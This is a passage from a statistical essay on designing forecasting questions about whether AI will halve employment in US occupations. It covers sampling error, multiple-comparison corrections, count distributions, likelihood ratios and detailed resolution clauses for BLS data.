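A forecaster can still include small occupations by combining them into a *basket*. Random errors in different occupations partly cancel out, so the basket has about the same RSE as a single occupation of its combined size. Ten occupations with 20,000 jobs each have individual RSEs of about 4%, while their total of 200,000 jobs has an RSE of about 1.4%. In the CPS, combining them lowers the RSE from about 23%, which is too high to be useful, to about 7%, which is tolerable.

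For example, electrical drafters have 17,920 jobs, mechanical drafters have 39,960, and drafters in the leftover category have 14,470. None of the three would meet a minimum of 50,000 jobs, but together they have 72,350. Their combined total, like that of Crane and Soto's group of coders, also stays the same when workers move between the three occupation codes.

A basket can also hide a collapse, just as the group of coders could. If mechanical drafters lost half their jobs and the other two categories held steady, the basket's total employment would fall by only 28%. The total halves only if losses are widespread or most of the basket's jobs are in the occupation that collapses. A basket that included one large, growing occupation could gain jobs even if all the others disappeared.

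Forecasters can also count how many occupations in the basket have halved, which shows individual collapses that a combined total can hide. This works well in OEWS for occupations with at least about 10,000 jobs, because a stable occupation of that size will almost never appear to halve through sampling error. A 45% fall could still be recorded as a halving, so "at least three of these ten will halve" is a safer forecast than "at least one will". In the CPS, a stable occupation of 20,000 workers has nearly a 2% chance of appearing to halve, so the combined total is the better measure there.

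Either way, the forecaster has to choose the basket's occupations before the window opens, using a rule that someone else could apply. For example, the basket could include every occupation with between 10,000 and 50,000 jobs that BLS rates as having very high exposure to AI. A basket chosen afterward might contain only occupations that happened to shrink.

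## Allowing for the number of occupations watched

The forecast "some occupation will lose half its jobs by 2030" is far easier to get right than "customer service representatives will lose half their jobs by 2030", because any of hundreds of occupations could make it true.

Suppose each of *n* occupations has the same chance *p* of halving during a window, and what happens to one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that none of them halves is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

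chance that at least one halves = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With the 830 categories in OEWS and *p* = 0.2%, the chance of at least one such loss in five years is 81%. The 0.2% is only an illustration, about a third of the rough five-year rate from 2009 to 2018. Even at this lower rate, someone who knew nothing about AI could predict every five years that some occupation will lose half its jobs, and be right about four times out of five.

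| Occupations watched | Chance of at least one halving, *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 18 (the length of Ernie's list on Manifold) | 3.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 33% | 70% |
| 830 | 81% | 99% |

Government statisticians have the same problem. *Multiple Comparisons*, a Census Bureau presentation by Hall and Wright (2021), compares the average commute in Virginia with those in the other 49 states and Washington, D.C. If all the averages were the same, each of the 50 tests would have a 10% chance of finding a false difference, and the chance of at least one false difference would be 99.5%.

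### Three corrections

The usual corrections start from a *p-value* for each occupation, which is the chance of a fall at least as steep if nothing unusual were going on. The table lists invented p-values for ten occupations, from smallest to largest. The other columns show how small each p-value must be under three well-known rules that all aim for a 5% error rate.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
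|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 to 0.0500 | 0.0300 to 0.0500 |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides 5% by the number of tests, so with ten occupations each p-value must be below 0.5%, and only one is. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of ten tests has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the occupations are independent.

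*Holm's method*, from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979), tests the smallest p-value against 5% ÷ 10, as Bonferroni does. If it passes, the next smallest is tested against 5% ÷ 9, the next against 5% ÷ 8, and so on until one fails. In the example it flags two occupations. The limit can loosen because, once we accept that one fall is unusual, only nine occupations could still produce a false alarm. Holm's illustration has ten tests, of which four have no effect, four have a huge effect and two have a moderate one. Bonferroni catches both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's method 56.5%. *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) calls Holm's method uniformly better because it never flags fewer occupations than Bonferroni and gives the same protection.

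The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The limit for the occupation at rank *i* is *i* × 5% ÷ 10. We find the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flag that occupation and every occupation with a smaller p-value. Here that p-value is 0.018, at rank 4, where the limit is 0.020, so the procedure flags four occupations.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, applied the procedure to a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's report claimed that one treatment reduced deaths in hospital, based on a p-value of 0.0095 from one of 15 comparisons of patients' outcomes after treatment. The Bonferroni correction leaves three of the 15 comparisons significant, not including the one for deaths, while Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure leaves four, including deaths.

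### What the corrections do to 830 occupations

With 830 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.00006, or one in 16,600. How hard that is to reach depends on what counts as "nothing unusual".

If it means that the occupation hasn't changed and the fall is sampling error, the limit is easy to reach. An occupation with about 42,000 jobs in OEWS typically has a relative standard error of 3%. Without correction, a measured fall of about 7% in such an occupation would be statistically significant. After correcting for 830 occupations, the fall has to be about 15%. A halving is significant with or without the correction, so as far as sampling error is concerned, the number of occupations watched hardly matters for large occupations.

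If "nothing unusual" means that occupations are declining the way they always have, the limit is almost impossible to meet. Handel followed 669 occupations for 19 years, which allows three back-to-back five-year windows, or about 2,000 cases. A new fall steeper than all of them would have a p-value of roughly one in 2,000, which is eight times the limit. With this data, the Bonferroni correction could therefore never flag an occupation, even one that lost all its jobs. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure could, but only if at least nine occupations had falls that steep in the same window.

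Naming occupations in advance solves most of this problem. If 0.6% of occupations halve in an ordinary five-year window, a drop of exactly half has a p-value of 0.6%. That passes a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level if the forecaster named no more than eight occupations. A forecaster who named only customer service would need no correction.

### Which error to worry about

The Bonferroni and Holm methods limit the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of even one false alarm among all the occupations watched. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged occupations that are false alarms. If nothing unusual is happening in any occupation, every flag is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is lower, so a rule that limits only that rate can flag more occupations.

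Benjamini and Hochberg think the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, matters when a single mistake would make the overall conclusion wrong. This applies to a bet that pays out when the first occupation loses half its jobs, because one false positive would settle it. It also applies to a headline announcing the first occupation that AI has wiped out.

The false discovery rate suits someone drawing up a list. A state agency choosing 20 occupations to investigate for retraining money can tolerate one false lead, and missing a real collapse would be worse. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which ran 25 related tests for each outcome, used Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for this reason. The study aimed for findings that were mostly right, and a stricter correction would have missed too many real effects.

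Researchers can also limit the number of tests they need to correct for. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), on working conditions and exposure to AI, applies Holm's method to the sixteen tests in its main comparison and labels everything else exploratory. A forecaster could similarly apply the correction to eight named occupations and only monitor a longer list.

### Counting the halvings

People who care whether collapses have become more common, and don't mind which occupations collapse, can skip the separate tests and count. With 830 occupations and *p* = 0.2%, history leads us to expect 830 × 0.002 = 1.66 halvings per window. When many things each have a small, independent chance of happening, the total roughly follows the *Poisson distribution*. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly *k* is

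λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. The occupations don't need equal chances, as long as each is small and they add up to λ.

| Halvings in the window | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 81% |
| 2 | 26% | 49% |
| 3 | 14% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 2% | 2.7% |

It would take at least five halvings to make the ordinary historical rate an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Four would be suggestive, and one or two would be unsurprising. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction for the 830 occupations watched.

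The test's weak point is the assumed rate of 0.2%. If the true rate is 0.6%, we should expect about five halvings, and the threshold rises to ten. The historical rate is uncertain by at least that much, so a count of six or seven would leave people arguing about the true rate. Revisions of the job codes can also create false halvings. Two or three of these would take the count halfway to the threshold, so either the count has to exclude them or the expected number has to include them.

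### Occupations fall together

The formulas above wrongly assume that occupations are independent. A recession cuts jobs across the construction trades at once, and a retail bankruptcy cuts jobs for both cashiers and stock clerks. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that during the pandemic, between 2019 and 2022, employment fell by an average of 5.6% in 117 OEWS occupations in areas such as food preparation, cleaning, personal care and sales, compared with 0.5% in ten groups of white-collar occupations.

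When occupations fall together, halvings cluster, so most windows have fewer than the average and a few have many more. This makes the chance of at least one halving lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case where the 830 occupations moved as 22 blocks, that chance would be about 4% instead of 81%. The chance of a high count rises, which makes the count test less reliable.

Earthquake forecasters face the same problem because large earthquakes set off aftershocks. Kagan (2016), in *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing*, examined worldwide counts of earthquakes above about magnitude 5 from 1969 to 2014, which averaged about 1,281 a year. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the average, but the variance of these counts was 88,191, or 69 times as large. Yearly counts typically differed from the average by about 300 earthquakes, while the Poisson formula implies 36. The formula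 therefore makes busy periods look much rarer than they are. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that Poisson forecasts understated the chance of a busy week by a factor of 8.3.

The standard fix is the *negative binomial distribution*, which has a second parameter that controls how widely the counts vary. The table applies it to the 1.66 halvings.

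| Variance ÷ average | At least one halving | Five or more | Count needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 81% | 2.7% | 5 |
| 2 | 68% | 8% | 6 |
| 4 | 54% | 11% | 8 |

Occasional severe recessions can double the variance. Suppose four windows in five are quiet, with one halving expected in each, and one in five includes a severe recession, with 4.3 expected. The average is still 1.66, but the variance is about 3.4, and the chance of five or more halvings rises to about 9%.

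The choice of distribution matters less when the evidence is strong. Twenty halvings in a window would be remarkable under every row of the table, but five would not. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tested forecasts under both distributions. Several failed under the Poisson and passed under the negative binomial, but only in borderline cases. Kagan also found that the Poisson distribution works tolerably for the very largest earthquakes, which are rare and mostly independent. Halvings are rare too, so their variance may be far below 69 times the average, though nobody seems to have measured it.

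The Bonferroni and Holm corrections work however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their correction works for independent tests, and others later extended the result to tests that tend to err in the same direction. According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), for bell-curve tests that look only for falls, this means no two tests may be negatively correlated. Recessions meet this condition, but a change in job codes that moves programmers into the count of software developers does not, because one count falls as the other rises.

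A stricter version of the procedure is safe in every case. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) attributes it to Benjamini and Yekutieli, who divided the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For 830 occupations that sum is 7.3, so a target of 5% becomes about 0.7%. That is a large reduction to guard against something that rarely happens. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) analyzes a design that Dobriban constructed to break the ordinary procedure, and finds that it raises the false discovery rate to only about 1.2% when the target is 1%.

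A bigger concern is that the false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions, while we get only one list. Sun calculates that when correlations between tests are typically about 0.1, the average false share barely changes, but the share in any one data set has a standard deviation of around 60% of the average. A list built to average 5% false alarms could easily have 2% or 8%. That result applies when the procedure flags a good fraction of its tests. With only a handful of flags among 830 occupations, the false share could be zero or half the list.

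Gan's study shows how much the treatment of dependence can matter with real occupations. He scored tasks by whether they involve *execution*, such as drafting a report, or *evaluation*, such as checking one. Since 2022, jobs have shrunk most in white-collar occupations that are heavy on both execution and AI use. Gan tried five cutoffs for "heavy". To allow for this, he shuffled the employment changes among occupations 2,000 times and recorded the strongest result from the five cutoffs each time. None of these was as strong as the real result, which gives a p-value of 0.0005.

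He then tested whether execution and AI use combined were worse than their separate effects added together, this time treating each family of related occupations as a unit that moves together. Of 1,024 possible rearrangements, 207 gave a result at least as strong, for a p-value of 0.202. The two tests address different questions, so dependence among related occupations isn't the only reason their results differ. But most of the slower growth in execution-heavy work came from differences between families, and his white-collar sample has only ten families.

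### Checking a rule against past windows

A forecaster can run the whole procedure on past data instead of assuming a distribution. The forecaster fixes the minimum size, source, window length and treatment of changed codes, applies them to each earlier window as if it were the present, and counts the occupations the rule reports as halved. Checking those cases by hand shows how many were real. The average reported count replaces the assumed 1.66, and the variation between windows shows how far to trust the Poisson formula.

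Earthquake forecasters call this a *pseudo-prospective* test. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) describes the common practice of using consecutive, non-overlapping windows, and treats the test as preparation for forecasting data that nobody has seen yet.

The windows should not overlap, because overlapping windows count the same event repeatedly. Annual figures from 1999 to 2018 contain 15 five-year windows, but only three of them fit end to end. The number of telephone operators fell by an average of 15% a year after 2009. At that steady pace, it would have fallen by more than half in each of the five windows starting between 2009 and 2013, so counting every window would count one collapse five times.

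The OEWS data from 1999 to 2024 cover five separate five-year windows. A record number of halvings in the next window would be weak evidence of a change, because the latest of six similar windows would have the highest count one time in six by chance. Getting that chance down to 5% would take at least 19 earlier windows, or 95 years of comparable data. Past counts can show that a rule produces too many false halvings, or that the Poisson formula is badly wrong. They can't establish on their own that a new count is abnormal, unless it is so far outside the old range that no reasonable distribution would include it.

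### Comparisons that nobody counts

Everything so far assumes we know how many comparisons there were. Someone who looks at the data before deciding what to measure has made many more comparisons than they report, often without noticing.

| Choice left open | How it can produce a halving |
|---|---|
| Window | Programmers lost 41% of their jobs in the ten years to 2018, but 56% in the 19 years to 2018 |
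| Source | Telemarketers lost 50.9% in BLS's projections data and 47% in OEWS |
| SOC level | If half of customer service jobs went, the detailed occupation would halve and its minor group would shrink by a quarter |
| Start year | Half of customer service jobs is 1.45 million counting from 2022 and 1.30 million counting from 2025 |
| Occupation | The steepest fall is easy to find once it has happened |

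Three windows, three sources and five start years give 45 ways to look at each occupation. Together they raise the chance of a false halving, but by less than 45-fold because they overlap so much. Counting how many of the 45 agree doesn't help much in telling whether a halving is real. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) estimated its main result in 200 ways and got a negative number 198 times. It does not treat the number of significant results as evidence, because the 200 versions depend heavily on one another.

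The estimated effect of AI on employment can depend heavily on the source of the AI usage data. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) ran the same employment regression with several measures of each occupation's AI use, drawn from different platforms and versions. All the results suggested that exposed occupations did worse, but the largest estimate was about 22 times the smallest.

Analysts are just as free to choose which occupations to include. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in the 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2%, or by 1.6% without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry. Excluding them is sensible, and it makes the fall eight times as large. Any of the 18 occupations could have been left out, and it is easier to find a good reason to exclude one that doesn't fit the pattern.

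The same article lists which of the 18 occupations have shrunk most since May 2022. Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks come first, down 26.2%. More than half of the fall needed to halve their 2022 number has therefore already happened, and a further 32% fall from the current level would complete it. A forecast made now that this will happen by 2030 would still sound as bold as Forrester's forecast for customer service. The forecaster would also have picked the occupation with the largest fall of the 18, and part of that fall may be noise or a change in coding that later reverses.

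The best protection is to write the plan down first. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard E1* requires its analysts to plan the data, tests and significance levels before they start, and to use the same level throughout. BLS did the equivalent when it projected the decline of photographic process workers. Metaculus also fixed its list of occupations in advance, but one of its criteria was that the media had described an occupation as at risk. That could favor occupations already in decline, so forecasters should measure the fall from the date they made the list.

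An analyst who did not plan the search in advance can repeat all of it on shuffled or past data, as Gan did with his five cutoffs. If searching every window, source and start year in an ordinary period usually turns up three halvings, finding three today is not evidence of anything unusual.

### Forecasting is a different job from testing

A forecaster doesn't need any of the three corrections. If customer service has a 3% chance of halving, it still has a 3% chance when someone is also watching 829 other occupations. What the forecaster does need is the chance that the question will resolve as "yes", which includes mistakes in both directions. If *r* is the chance of a real halving, *m* the chance that the published figures miss it, and *f* the chance that they show a halving that didn't happen, then

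chance of "yes" = *r* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *r* is 3%, *m* is 30% because OEWS averages three years of answers, and *f* is 1% because a code revision falls inside the window. The chance of "yes" is then 3.1%, which is close to the 3% chance of a real halving only by coincidence. Nearly a third of the "yes" outcomes would be false.

Someone reading the news in 2031 would instead want to know how much a recorded halving should change their mind. That depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the evidence if one theory is true divided by its chance if the other is true. The p-value isn't enough, because it is calculated under only one of the theories.

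This example uses made-up numbers for 200 large occupations and two theories. Under "history", each occupation has a 0.2% chance of losing half its jobs in the window, so we expect 0.4 halvings. Under "mass displacement", each has a 5% chance, so we expect 10. The chance of at least one halving is 33% under history and nearly 100% under displacement, so learning only that at least one occupation has halved favors displacement by about 3 to 1. Learning that exactly one has halved is quite different evidence, because it means the other 199 have not.

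| Large occupations that halve | Chance under history | Chance under displacement | Which theory it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.005% | History, 15,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.05% | History, 590 to 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.2% | History, 24 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.8% | Neither |
| 4 | 0.07% | 1.9% | Displacement, 26 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.006% | 3.8% | Displacement, 660 to 1 |

Someone who gave displacement a 20% chance beforehand should raise it to 43% on learning that at least one occupation has lost half its jobs, but cut it to about 0.04% on learning that only one has. Readers of a newspaper story about the first occupation to collapse usually learn only that there has been at least one, and have to look up whether there were others.

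Three halvings would easily pass the count test, since the chance of three or more is less than 1% under history. But exactly three is just as improbable under displacement, so the result doesn't favor either theory and suggests that both are wrong. Under a milder theory with an average of three halvings, that result would have a 22% chance, about 30 times its chance under history or displacement.

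The 590 to 1 ratio is fragile because it assumes the displacement theory makes a precise forecast. Someone who expects mass displacement might be unsure how fast employers will move, and so expect ten halvings on average but consider anything from none to 30 plausible. If we give their forecast a variance of 60 instead of 10, a count of exactly one favors history by only about 6 to 1, while "at least one" still favors displacement by about 3 to 1. People who predict displacement can fairly use this wider range if they state it before the count is known.

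Naming the occupation in advance makes a halving much stronger evidence for displacement. With the same inputs, if customer service is the only occupation named, a halving there has a 5% chance under displacement and a 0.2% chance under history, which favors displacement by 25 to 1. A 1% chance of a false resolution under both theories lowers the ratio to 5 to 1, because most of the halvings recorded under history would then be errors.

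## A criterion that survives these problems

Careful wording can protect a forecast from most of these problems. The table shows a draft question about customer service representatives, opened in December 2026. It resolves "yes" if the occupation loses half its jobs.

| Clause | Draft wording | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Customer service representatives, SOC code 43-4051, named before the question opens | Someone picks the steepest fall after seeing it |
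| Source | The national count in OEWS, as BLS first publishes it | One side reads the employer survey, the other the household survey |
| Start | 2,595,750 jobs in May 2025, which puts the line at 1,297,875 | Each side counts from the year that suits it |
| Minimum size | At least 50,000 jobs at the start | One employer's paperwork halves a tiny occupation |
| Precision | A relative standard error (RSE) of 5% or less at the start | Sampling error produces the fall |
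| Window | The count is at or below the line in the release for May 2031 or an earlier one | A halving by May 2030 shows up too late to count |
| Persistence | The next release is also at or below the line | A one-year error settles the question |
| Changed codes | If BLS splits the code, add the pieces. If it merges or redefines the code, use the wider group at both dates, but only if 43-4051 had at least 90% of the group's jobs at the start. Otherwise return all stakes | Relabeling looks like job loss, or a merger hides it |
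| Changed method | If BLS recalculates the starting figure, use the new one | A new formula moves the count |
| Total employment | No adjustment, but the settlement notice also gives the change in all jobs | The loser blames a recession afterward |
| Missing data | The fallback clause below | A blank cell counts as zero |

Customer service easily passes the size and precision tests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the occupation had 2,858,710 jobs in May 2023, with an RSE of 0.5%.

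The window runs a year past May 2030 because OEWS lags. If an occupation declined steadily and had lost half its jobs by May 2030, the full loss would show up only in the release for May 2031. The drawback of the extra year is that a somewhat slower decline might also qualify.

The closing date also has to allow time for the data to be published. A Manifold question about writers and designers had a closing date in 2025, but its creator then realized that the 2025 figures would not come out until 2026. Under the draft, the question would normally resolve "no" in spring 2032 and could resolve "yes" as late as spring 2033.

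Leaving out an adjustment for total employment has a fairly small effect. A slump that cut every occupation's jobs by 10% would account for only a fifth of the loss needed to halve an occupation's employment. An adjustment would also hide AI job losses that hit every occupation at once.

A hiring freeze alone would probably not produce a "yes". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* now projects 289,500 openings a year, about 11% of the occupation, so five years without hiring would shrink it by 44%.

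### When the code changes

Photographic work shows why the code clause needs to be so detailed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 50,690 photographic processing machine operators and, under a separate code, 21,090 photographic process workers. The 2010 revision merged the two codes, and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 50,570 jobs under the merged code.

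Someone who followed the machine operators' old code would conclude that the occupation had vanished, while comparing that code with the merged one would show almost no change. Adding the two old codes together gives a fall of 30%, which is correct for the pair but leaves the change for machine operators alone unknown. They had 71% of the pair's jobs in 2007, so the draft would return all stakes.

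The definition of an occupation code can also change while its number stays the same. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* excluded people who mainly did sales or repair from 43-4051. The current definition also excludes people who mainly do installation or technical support. The person settling the question therefore has to compare definitions as well as code numbers.

### When the figures stop

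Official data have been interrupted twice since the start of 2025. In one case, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the May 2024 OEWS figures on April 2, 2025 without Colorado's, because the state's new unemployment insurance system had disrupted the payroll data that OEWS relies on. BLS released Colorado's figures on July 23, according to its *Notice Regarding Publication of Colorado Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (2025). It did not revise the national figures, which it says the problem may have affected marginally. Colorado has only about 2% of US jobs, so the problem could hardly affect a bet on whether an occupation will lose half its jobs nationally.

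The federal shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 did more damage. It delayed the May 2025 OEWS figures from late March or early April to May 15, 2026, but their response rate was normal. The household survey permanently lost a month of data. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, it has no estimates for October or the fourth quarter, and its response rate fell to a record low of 64.0% in November. BLS still published averages for 2025, but warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

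Erika McEntarfer, a former BLS commissioner, explained at the time that the agency could collect October's payroll data later but could not do the same for the household survey. According to the Associated Press' *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report* (2025), President Trump had fired her after a disappointing July jobs report. A question writer can do little about political pressure on the agency except name a second source in advance.

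This is the fallback clause:

- If a release is late, the question waits. If BLS publishes national figures with some states missing, the national figures count.
- A dash, a blank cell or a withheld figure is missing data. It is never zero.
- If BLS has not published the counts needed by the end of 2033, the CPS settles the question. It resolves "yes" if the survey's average number of full-time customer service representatives is 964,000 or less in both 2030 and 2031.
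- The code clause applies to the CPS too. If the CPS series has also ended, all stakes go back.

The 964,000 is half of the 2025 average of 1,928,000 in FRED. The 2024 average was 1,936,000, so the missing October data probably made little difference. The CPS doesn't pool three years of answers, so it needs no extra year. The CPS is only partly independent as a backup, since BLS publishes both surveys and a shutdown can interrupt both.

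Each source has to be compared with its own starting figure. OEWS gives 81,580 telemarketers in May 2023, while Data USA, which republishes Census Bureau survey data, gives 27,458 in 2024. Someone who switched from OEWS to Data USA would record a fall of 66% in about a year.

The clause also rules out estimates by private firms. Lightcast's *Lean on Us for Colorado Data* describes extending Colorado's 2023 occupation figures using 2024 payroll trends. This method is reasonable for most customers, but it tends to miss an occupation's collapse within an industry because it assumes that employers still use roughly the same mix of workers.

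### What the draft would have returned

The table applies the same rules to past cases, with a five-year window plus the extra year.

| Occupation | Start | Line | Answer | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers, from May 2004 | 410,360 | 205,180 | No | Spring 2011 |
| Telemarketers, from May 2018 | 164,160 | 82,080 | Yes | April 2025 |
| Photographic process workers, from May 2011 | 50,570 | 25,285 | Yes | About spring 2018 |
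| Executive secretaries, from May 2009 | 1.37 million | 685,000 | Stakes returned | Spring 2013 at the latest |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* gives the first starting figure for telemarketers. Seven years later, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* still listed 258,060 telemarketers, far above the threshold.

They did halve later, in a window that ends after Handel's data do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 81,580 jobs in May 2023, 50.3% fewer than in May 2018. That was only 500 jobs below the halfway mark, about a fifth of the count's standard error, so a rule without the persistence clause would have settled the question almost by chance. By May 2025 the count was 58,430, which removed any doubt. BLS changed its method in 2021, so the draft would use the recalculated figure for 2018. If that were a few percent lower,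 the "yes" would have come in May 2026 instead.

All but six months of that window came before ChatGPT's release, so this halving had little or nothing to do with generative AI. A headcount criterion would still have been met.

The date for photographic process workers is an estimate. BLS's projections data, which include the self-employed, put their number at 28,800 in 2014 and, as AARP reports, 17,100 in 2018. If the number fell steadily between those years, it was about 22,000 in 2016 and 20,000 in 2017, both below the line. The answer would have come about three years after Molgaard's date for the halving. The May 2011 count was still more than half the 2004 peak of 86,300, so the first halving came later than the 2010 date that a steady decline would imply.

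That occupation exceeded the minimum size by only 570 jobs. CommercialCafe's *Fastest-Shrinking Jobs in the U.S. Lose Ground to New Technology* reports that the occupation lost nearly 88% of its jobs after 2012. About 5,750 were left in the early 2020s, so the 2012 count must have been around 48,000, too few for the occupation to make a list drawn up that year.

For executive secretaries, a rule that followed the job title would have recorded a 58% loss by May 2018. The persistence clause could not have prevented this, because a change of code is permanent. The code clause prevents it by returning the stakes, but that leaves the question unanswered. A question writer who expects a revision can avoid this by asking about a wider group from the start, such as all secretaries and administrative assistants.

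### Counting halvings in a fixed list

The second version of the question is how many occupations on a list will lose half their jobs. The list has roughly 400 occupations: every OEWS occupation that had at least 50,000 jobs and an RSE of 5% or less in May 2025, except the "all other" categories. The other clauses stay the same.

The question should also state how many halvings to expect from the historical rate, so that nobody can choose the comparison afterward. The rough five-year rate for all occupations is 0.6%, but in Handel's tally, occupations with at least 50,000 jobs collapsed about two-thirds as often as the average. That suggests a rate of about 0.4%, and the extra year might raise it to 0.5%, which would make the expected number two.

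Forecasters should predict the number of halvings, since an exact count is much better evidence than "at least one". A site that needs a yes-or-no question could ask whether there will be nine or more. If halvings cluster so much that the variance of the count is four times its average of two, an ordinary window would produce nine or more about 4% of the time. If the true average were three, that would happen 7.5% of the time.

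Telemarketers are on the list and may be one of the expected two. They lost 28% of their jobs between May 2023 and May 2025, and at that pace they would lose half of the remaining jobs by mid-2029. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a slower decline of 21.4% by 2035. The steepest fall in its *Fastest declining occupations, 2025 and projected 2035* is 34.4%, for word processors and typists, so the official projections imply an answer of zero to this question.

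If a code change removes an occupation from the list, the expected number should fall in proportion. The settlement notice should also report how many halvings occurred in occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rated as very highly exposed to AI when the question opened. This number would not prove that AI was the cause, but a total made up mostly of factory jobs would suggest another cause.

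### Late answers and faster signals

These precautions delay the answer. Suppose every employer dismissed slightly more than half its representatives in June 2026. The first release to show the whole fall would be the one for May 2029, published in spring 2030. The confirming release would follow in spring 2031, so the question would resolve nearly five years after the dismissals.

Dropping the persistence clause would save a year. That might be worthwhile for customer service, where sampling error is negligible. The extra year is worth having for occupations near 50,000 jobs, and even a larger occupation can land almost exactly on the threshold, as telemarketers did. A site could also announce a provisional answer after the first release.

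The household survey is faster, and for an occupation this large it is precise enough to be useful.

| Customer service representatives | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, full-time, annual average | 2,157,000 | 1,936,000 | 1,928,000 | −10.6% |
| OEWS, May | 2,858,710 | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −9.2% |

The two surveys agree fairly well on the total fall but not on its timing. The household survey shows nearly all of it in 2024, while OEWS spreads it evenly over both years, as a survey that pools three years of answers would. If the household figures are right, the 4.8% fall that OEWS shows for the year to May 2025 partly reflects earlier losses, and the decline may since have stalled. Each household figure has a sampling error of a little over 2%, so the fall in 2024 is probably real, but the survey could have missed a small decline in 2025.

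Payroll records are faster still. The ADP data behind *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* are monthly, but they cover a fixed set of firms, so they would miss a new company that takes customers from older ones. They also fail the stability test in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, which rules out figures that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure.

BLS's monthly payroll survey counts jobs by industry, not occupation. Only 8% of customer service representatives, for example, work in business support services, the industry that includes contract call centers. Fewer employers also respond in time for the first estimate than in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*, so early figures are based on less information.

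Job postings should fall before headcount does, since employers tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. But BLS does not publish job openings by occupation, so forecasters have to rely on private counts of advertisements. Postings can also fall because fewer workers are quitting, even when the number of jobs hasn't changed.

These signals are useful for updating a forecast while the question is open. None of them should settle it.

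### Who would trade on it

A well-written question is of little use if nobody forecasts it, and questions like these have attracted little money. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* finds that more than 80% of trading on Polymarket, a large prediction market, is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Kalshi, a rival, had a market on whether AI would be employers' top stated reason for job cuts in May 2026. Traders had put in $21,000 about a week before it was due to resolve, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI be the #1 reason for job cuts in May?*. A reader of Empiricrafting called Metaculus's $35,000 prize pool tiny and compared it with the $1 million traded on a single video game match.

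Long questions also tie up traders' money. *How AI will save prediction markets* gives the example of a year-long contract with an expected profit of 5% when government bonds pay 6%. A skilled trader will buy the bonds and not correct the contract's price.

This matters more for the draft question, which could take six years to settle. Suppose every trader thinks the chance of a halving is 3% and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A share that pays $1 if the answer is "no" is worth

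0.97 ÷ 1.04⁶ ≈ $0.77

today. Nobody would pay more than that for it, so the price of "yes" could stay as high as 23 cents. A newspaper could then report that the market sees a 23% chance of collapse when every trader believes it is 3%. A platform can avoid this by paying interest on stakes. It could also run a chain of one-year questions about the next OEWS count.

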